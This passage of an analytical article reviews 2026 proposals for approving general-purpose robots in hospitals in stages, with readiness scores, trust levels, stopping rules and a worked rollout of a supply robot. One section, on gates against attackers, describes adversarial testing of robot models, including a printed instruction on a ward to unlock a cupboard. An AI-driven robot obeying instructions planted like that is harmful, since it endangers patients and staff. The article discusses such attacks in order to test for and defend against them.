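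They also acknowledge that humanoids still often lose their balance, that wheeled robots may suit the early jobs better, and that no meaningful studies show humanoids are safe or improve surgical results.

Their plan for supervision needs the most work. They imagine one experienced nurse overseeing robots in several operating rooms, much as an anaesthetist oversees several nurse anaesthetists. But a nurse anaesthetist is a trained professional who knows when to call for help. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that robots can overwhelm people by deferring to them too readily. If each robot needs three minutes of help after every 20 minutes of work, on average, a nurse supervising four robots would be busy about half the time, and more than a third of the calls would have to wait. A gate for this stage should therefore require evidence of how many robots one person can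 supervise.

### A score that one failure can block

A benchmark tests whether a robot can do a task. Ando (2026), of Panasonic in Singapore, argues in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that a buyer also needs to know whether people can install, supervise, update and secure the robot at a particular site. Ando proposes reporting the answers as a "readiness vector", a list of separate scores, because a single total could hide a serious weakness.

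The five critical dimensions are safety, cybersecurity, governance, readiness for updates and awareness of the "site envelope". The site envelope extends the operating domain to cover work routines, connections to other software and the limits of what the model can interpret. A hospital delivery robot may be inside its mapped area but outside its site envelope if, for example, the lifts are overloaded or a ward has changed its routine.

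One way to write the blocking rule in Ando's terms is

Ψ = ∏ I(s_g ≥ θ_g) × Σ w_j s_j

where Ψ is the overall readiness score, s_g is the robot's score on critical dimension g, and θ_g is the minimum for that dimension. The function I equals 1 if the score reaches the minimum and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol ∏ multiplies these results, so a single failure makes Ψ zero. The sum on the right covers the ordinary dimensions, each with a score s_j and a weight w_j.

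Suppose a hospital requires at least 0.8 on every critical dimension. A robot scores 0.9 for safety, 0.9 for security, 0.85 for governance and 0.85 for its site envelope, but only 0.6 for updates, because its developer can't reliably restore an earlier version. It also scores 0.95 for doing its tasks, 0.9 for reliability and 0.8 for integrating with the hospital's systems. The plain average is 0.84, but the blocking rule reduces the robot's overall score to zero because its update score is below 0.8.

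The principle is sound, but the result depends on how someone turns evidence into a number between 0 and 1. A safety score of 0.9 means little unless we know how many injuries it allows. A hospital would do better to set each minimum in units it can count, such as hard contacts per 1,000 hours or failed attempts to restore the previous software version.

Ando also proposes a short "deployment-evidence card" for research papers, which would be easier to adopt. Researchers would list the number of trials, every kind of human intervention, the setup time, the safety monitor and the conditions they excluded, and write "not measured" where they have no data. A small laboratory could fill one in with little effort. If Figure AI had published one for its BMW pilot, it would have been obvious that the accuracy and intervention results were missing.

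### Six levels of trustworthiness

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, grade the strength of the case for trusting a robot with a particular job:

| Level | What the evidence supports | What happens when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No claim yet, however good the demonstrations | Unknown |
| T1 | Narrow, predefined behaviour within physical limits | A person who is always watching steps in |
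| T2 | Selected skills under monitoring | The robot can stop, but may need a person to take over in time |
| T3 | A complete task under stated conditions | The robot recovers from specified problems or asks for help early enough |
| T4 | Several tasks in a validated domain | The robot handles foreseeable failures without immediate help |
| T5 | A claim that stays valid as models, tasks and sites change | A managed process restricts or withdraws permission |

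Assessors consider the robot's capability, its safety, the engineering of the whole system, the evidence, and how the robot is governed in use. The robot's level can't be higher than the level supported by its weakest safety-critical dimension. If a robot's capability would justify T4 and its safeguards T3, but the evidence supports only T2, the robot is at T2.

This cap is more useful to a hospital than a pass-or-fail rule because a robot with one weakness can keep working under tighter supervision. Like a readiness level, a T level applies only to a stated task, place and configuration. A robot can drop a level when its evidence expires, its monitoring fails or someone changes its software.

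Yang and colleagues also suggest a better measure than the completion rate. Their safe-success rate is the share of trials in which the robot finishes the task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose a robot completes 955 of 1,000 deliveries but hits someone during 15 of those 955. Its completion rate is 95.5 percent and its safe-success rate is 94 percent. Both figures look good, so the 15 collisions should be reported separately, along with how badly each person was hurt. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting severity for this reason.

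The proposal leaves the numerical thresholds to each industry. Until an industry sets them, two assessors could give the same robot different levels. Salespeople may also advertise a "T4 robot" without naming the task.

### Permission for one task at one site

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, are more willing to give numbers. They work for Wybe Labs, which has drafted its own certification scheme for robots. Under their plan, testers check the AI model, an independent body certifies the complete robot, and a site's operator then authorises one robot to do one class of task there.

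The authorisation limits how much autonomy a robot can have. A robot that physically assists people may work only under live supervision, and one that keeps learning on site gets less autonomy than one whose model is frozen. Evidence from a factory doesn't count in a care home, nor does evidence from a care home count in a private house. Eide and Holt thus treat the home as the hardest setting, whereas Kernbach and colleagues treat it as a place to practise. Eide and Holt's view seems more accurate for a robot with arms, since a home has no trained staff to step in.

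To work near people in a care institution without constant supervision, a robot must meet these conditions:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that type of task at that site
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour
- correct use of a fallback procedure in at least 98 percent of exceptions
- no unresolved near miss or injury.

In the fallback procedure, the robot secures whatever it is holding, announces the problem, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the person responsible and waits.

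Over 400 hours, the intervention limit allows one intervention. A robot whose true intervention rate is twice the limit would still pass about 41 percent of the time, and one whose true rate is exactly at the limit would fail 26 percent of the time. Completing the 400 hours without an injury rules out only injury rates above one per 133 hours. Eide and Holt say that nobody has validated their values and that they expect to revise them. Publishing a number is still an improvement, because other people can do this arithmetic and propose a better one.

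The stopping rule takes effect without a manager's decision. A near miss or minor injury suspends the authorisation, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. This removes much of the temptation to keep the robot running for financial reasons. But nurses who depend on the robot may stop reporting near misses if every report means losing it, so the robot's own sensors should count as many near misses as possible.

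*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) sets numerical limits for a gate in simulation. A robot arm must succeed in at least 92 percent of its grasps, drop no more than 3 percent of objects, never collide with anything, and pass two tests against a baseline. Kim's most useful result is that a high score in one simulator may not carry over to another. A version of Nvidia's GR00T model succeeded in 97.65 percent of trials in one simulator but failed all 68 industrial scenarios in another, while a simple scripted program completed all 68. All seven learned models that Kim tried failed every scenario, so the way they connected to the new simulator may be part of the reason. Even so, the first score alone would not have warned a buyer of the failures.

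### Gates against attackers

A perspective article in *npj Health Systems* proposes six gates for healthcare robots and pays more attention to deliberate attacks. *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) reports that the framework calls for safety checks throughout a robot's life. The framework requires encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs. Testers should also try to trick the model with misleading text, images and sounds. Filters should judge what an input means instead of searching for banned words, and they should cover every kind of input the robot receives. On a ward, that could include a printed instruction to unlock a cupboard.

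Security needs its own gate because operating without incident is weak evidence that a robot is secure. The rule of three assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate, but an attacker can wait until the robots have run for 10,000 hours without incident and then attack them all at once.

### Has anyone tested the gates?

The proposals use different terms but have much in common. They call for evaluating the whole robot in its setting, and they allow approval to lapse. Most also rule out letting good performance make up for poor safety.

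*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) adds a principle that the others use less directly. It proposes limiting what a robot may do according to how well people could recover from its credible failures, even if the robot is competent. Someone must be able to notice the failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat the result, and the possible damage must be bounded. If a robot that repositions patients fails these criteria, its approver should restrict it, send it back for redesign or refuse permission.

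No one has shown that robots that pass any of these gates go on to hurt fewer people. Ando says that the readiness vector lacks large-scale validation, and Liu and Liu say that their framework needs empirical testing. Ando does describe a test, in which researchers would score robots at the start of their pilots and then count later interventions and incidents per hour of use. If the high scorers did no better, the dimensions or weights would have to change.

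Such a study is feasible for minor incidents. Suppose low-scoring robots have one incident per 1,000 hours and high-scoring robots have half as many. Researchers would need about 45,000 hours from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For injuries 100 times rarer, they would need about 4.5 million hours from each.

Evidence from public health gives a reason to doubt readiness scores. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) cites a reassessment of an index that scored countries on their preparedness for epidemics. Countries with higher scores had more deaths per person early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but the pattern later reversed. The reassessment concluded that the value of such a score depends partly on what governments do afterwards. The reversal is a fair argument for readiness scores, but a hospital can also earn a high score for its emergency plan and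 then leave the supervisor's post empty. Approvers should therefore give more weight to what happens during a stage than to the score at its start.

Small developers complain instead that long lists of required evidence favour large companies. Ando shares this concern and suggests running low-cost simulated tests before field trials, which would still take place. The simulated tests would help with software faults, but someone would have to pay for the hours of testing on a real ward.

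### The older systems side by side

None of the older systems would be enough for a general-purpose robot, partly because each answers a different question:

| System | Question answered | Thing judged | Evidence | Who decides | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness levels | Has this technology worked, and in what conditions? | One technology | Tests in increasingly realistic settings | Programme managers, advised by assessors | People apply one part's rating to the whole machine |
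| Medical device classes | How much harm could it do? | A device and its intended use | From none to clinical trials, depending on the class and route | The FDA, or a certifier in the EU | A comparison with an older device replaces testing |
| Clinical trial phases | How many people should face an unproven treatment? | One fixed treatment | Results from a smaller group | Ethics committees, monitoring boards and regulators | A convenient measurement replaces the outcome that matters |
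| California's vehicle permits | May the car drive without a test driver, and then carry the public? | A company's vehicles in a stated domain | Test miles, incident data and a description of the safety case | The DMV, plus a second agency for fares | The required miles are too few to reveal rare harm |

A hospital could combine the useful parts. It could rate the robot separately for each task and place, require more evidence when the worst credible harm is more severe, expose a few people to the robot before many, and keep the authority to put a supervisor back beside it.

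### Gates for a hospital supply robot

The following plan is an illustration. No standard prescribes its speeds, forces and hours, which are guesses that a hospital would have to replace with its own values.

The imaginary robot has wheels and one arm, and weighs 130 kg. It takes linen, gloves and dressings from a storeroom to the nurses' station. It never handles medicines or deliberately touches patients. A vision-language-action model recognises the items and chooses the movements. A separate controller, which the model cannot change, limits speed and force and blocks any task that isn't on a short list.

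Liu and Liu's criteria help decide where the arm may move. If the robot drops a packet of gloves, someone will notice and pick it up, but if it catches an infusion line, a nurse may not notice for several minutes, and by then the patient may have missed a dose. A mechanical lock therefore holds the arm still everywhere except in the storeroom, where the arm moves only when the door is shut and nobody is inside.

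| Stage | Place and length | People nearby | Speed and force limits | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | Fenced test area, one robot | Trained staff outside the fence | 0.8 metres per second, 100 newtons | Engineer with a stop button |
| 2. Mock ward | Copy of the ward, one robot | Nurses, and volunteers playing patients | 0.4 metres per second, 50 newtons | Engineer beside the robot |
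| 3. Escorted | One ward, one robot, 30 days | Patients, visitors and staff | Same as stage 2 | Trained escort within reach |
| 4. Unescorted | Same ward, one robot, 150 days | Patients, visitors and staff | Same as stage 2 | Trained supervisor on the ward |
| 5. Five wards | Ten robots, 90 days | Patients, visitors and staff | Same as stage 2 | One supervisor on each ward |
| 6. Ten hospitals | 100 robots | Patients, visitors and staff | Same as stage 2 | One supervisor on each ward |

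From stage 2 onward the limits on speed and force stay the same, so a faster robot can't explain any injuries that appear when the escort leaves. The robots work 16 hours a day, and each gate has its own evidence, stopping rule and signatures:

| Stage | Evidence needed to leave it | Stopping rule | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | 300 staged obstacles and faults, with a safe stop each time | One failed stop: repair the robot and start again | Manufacturer's safety engineer and an outside tester |
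| 2. Mock ward | 300 staged encounters with no contact above the limit, and nurses who stop an unannounced fault within two seconds | Contact above the limit: back to stage 1 | Hospital engineer and the ward's head nurse |
| 3. Escorted | 480 hours with no injury and at most two rescues by the escort | An injury or a third rescue: back to stage 2 | Hospital safety board |
| 4. Unescorted | 2,400 hours with no injury | An injury: back to stage 3 | Hospital safety board |
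| 5. Five wards | 14,400 hours with no injury | An injury, or 11 light contacts in a month: halt all ten, then resume with escorts | Safety board and an outside body |
| 6. Ten hospitals | Yearly renewal, based on injuries per hour | A serious injury anywhere: halt all 100 | Outside body |

The laboratory tests should include deliberate faults. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends starting with harmless materials and conservative limits, and adding failed sensors and bad calibration before anyone leaves a machine unattended. As *Physical AI* points out, testers also need to check that the monitors, brakes and fallback controls work together during a fault, and to record what they did not test. For this robot, they might disconnect a camera while the arm is pulling out a full drawer.

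The limit of 11 light contacts assumes an approved rate of one per 1,000 hours, or about five in the 4,800 hours that ten robots together run each month. It gives a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any month and an 85 percent chance of catching a tripled rate within the first month. A bigger fleet makes the alarm more sensitive, which is a reason to eventually deploy more than one robot.

The safety board should include a nurse, a patients' representative and an engineer from outside the hospital. *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* also gives the decision to a multidisciplinary team instead of the developers, and has nurses define the tasks and when the robot must call for help. *Retired medical simulation manikins as a development platform for physically assistive robots* describes a roadmap in which an independent team applies measurable exit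 criteria and a hospital may stop at any stage. The gates proposed here should also let a hospital stop at one escorted linen robot if it is satisfied with that.

The outside body is harder to find, since a robot that carries linen is probably not a medical device. Until a regulator takes on the job, the hospital's insurer could provide the second signature, because it would lose money if the robots hurt people.

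Supply robots are a sensible place to begin. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a systematic review, found very high task success in hospital logistics and telepresence, with organisational problems as the main barrier, though it included only three logistics studies. Eide and Holt note that Diligent Robotics reports more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries by its robot Moxi. If none of those deliveries injured anyone, the injury rate is probably below one per 400,000 deliveries. The company's figure covers only deliveries, so an approver would also need the number of injuries.

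### What ninety clean days would show

Ten robots working 16 hours a day for 90 days accumulate 14,400 hours of operation. If nobody gets hurt, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the injury rate is no higher than about one per 4,800 hours. That limit is about 18 times the American workplace injury rate. At the limit, the ten robots would injure about 12 people a year.

The ninety days should include breaks for review, because the robots start with only 2,400 unescorted hours. That record would not rule out as many as 18 injuries in the next 14,400 hours. The board can reduce the risk by reviewing the robots each time they double their injury-free hours, which happens after 15 days and again after 45. The record at the start of each period between reviews would then rule out more than about three injuries in that period.

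Ten robots would need nearly four and a half years to accumulate the 260,000 clean hours required to match the workplace rate, and 100 robots would need a little over five months.

The larger fleet would injure ten times as many people per day on average, but both fleets run the same number of hours to produce the same evidence, so they would injure the same number of people on average if nobody intervened. The larger fleet would, however, injure more people while the hospital investigates the first injury. Suppose the true rate is one injury per 4,800 hours, and that it takes two weeks to investigate the first injury and halt the robots. In that time, ten robots would cause about 0.5 further injuries on average and 100 robots would cause about 4.7. An immediate halt removes most of this difference, which is why the stopping rule comes before the investigation. It can't help with a fault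 that makes every robot fail in the same hour, or with harm that takes weeks to notice, such as infections from a contaminated tray.

The hospital therefore has to choose between expanding slowly and accepting uncertainty. If it keeps ten robots until it has the evidence, the manufacturer will probably have replaced the model long before then, and other hospitals will have gone without a useful machine. If it moves to 100 robots after ninety days, it must admit that it has not shown them to be as safe as ordinary work. Expanding early can be reasonable for a slow cart with a locked arm, because most of its unseen faults should cause nothing worse than bruises, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that lifts patients.

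Even a robot fleet that matched the workplace rate would have a 15 percent chance of injuring someone during the ninety days. After an injury, the board could investigate and extend the stage, but a single injury in 14,400 hours would raise the upper limit to about one per 3,000 hours.

### An update on day 45

Suppose the developer retrains the model halfway through the ninety days. Under the strict view in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a change to any safety-relevant component creates a new unit that must be reassessed. The old version then has 7,200 hours without an injury, and the new one starts from zero. If the second half also passes without an injury, the upper limit on the injury rate for the version in use is one per 2,400 hours, twice as high as it would have been without the update. Counting each old hour as a tenth of a new one lowers the limit only to one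 per 2,640 hours.

Monthly updates make the problem much worse. Ten robots accumulate 4,800 hours in the 30 days between updates, so under the strict rule no version ever has a limit better than one injury per 1,600 hours, however many years the robots run.

The hospital could carry over part of its record each time. If it keeps a share d of its accumulated hours at every update, the total levels off at

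4,800 / (1 − d)

Reaching 260,000 hours requires a d of about 0.98, which means the hospital would have to believe that every monthly update left about 98 percent of its past evidence valid. With 100 robots, the required share falls to about 82 percent, which is still a lot to assume about a retrained model.

It is better to freeze the parts that prevent the worst injuries and let the model change. Freezing the model for years would solve the counting problem but leave known faults in place. If the speed limiter, force limiter and arm lock stay the same, the hospital can reasonably carry over most of its evidence about how hard the robot can hit someone, but not its evidence about which cupboard the robot opens or whether it blocks a doorway, because those depend on the model. The board should therefore keep a separate count of hours for each kind of harm, and an update should reset only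 the counts it could affect.
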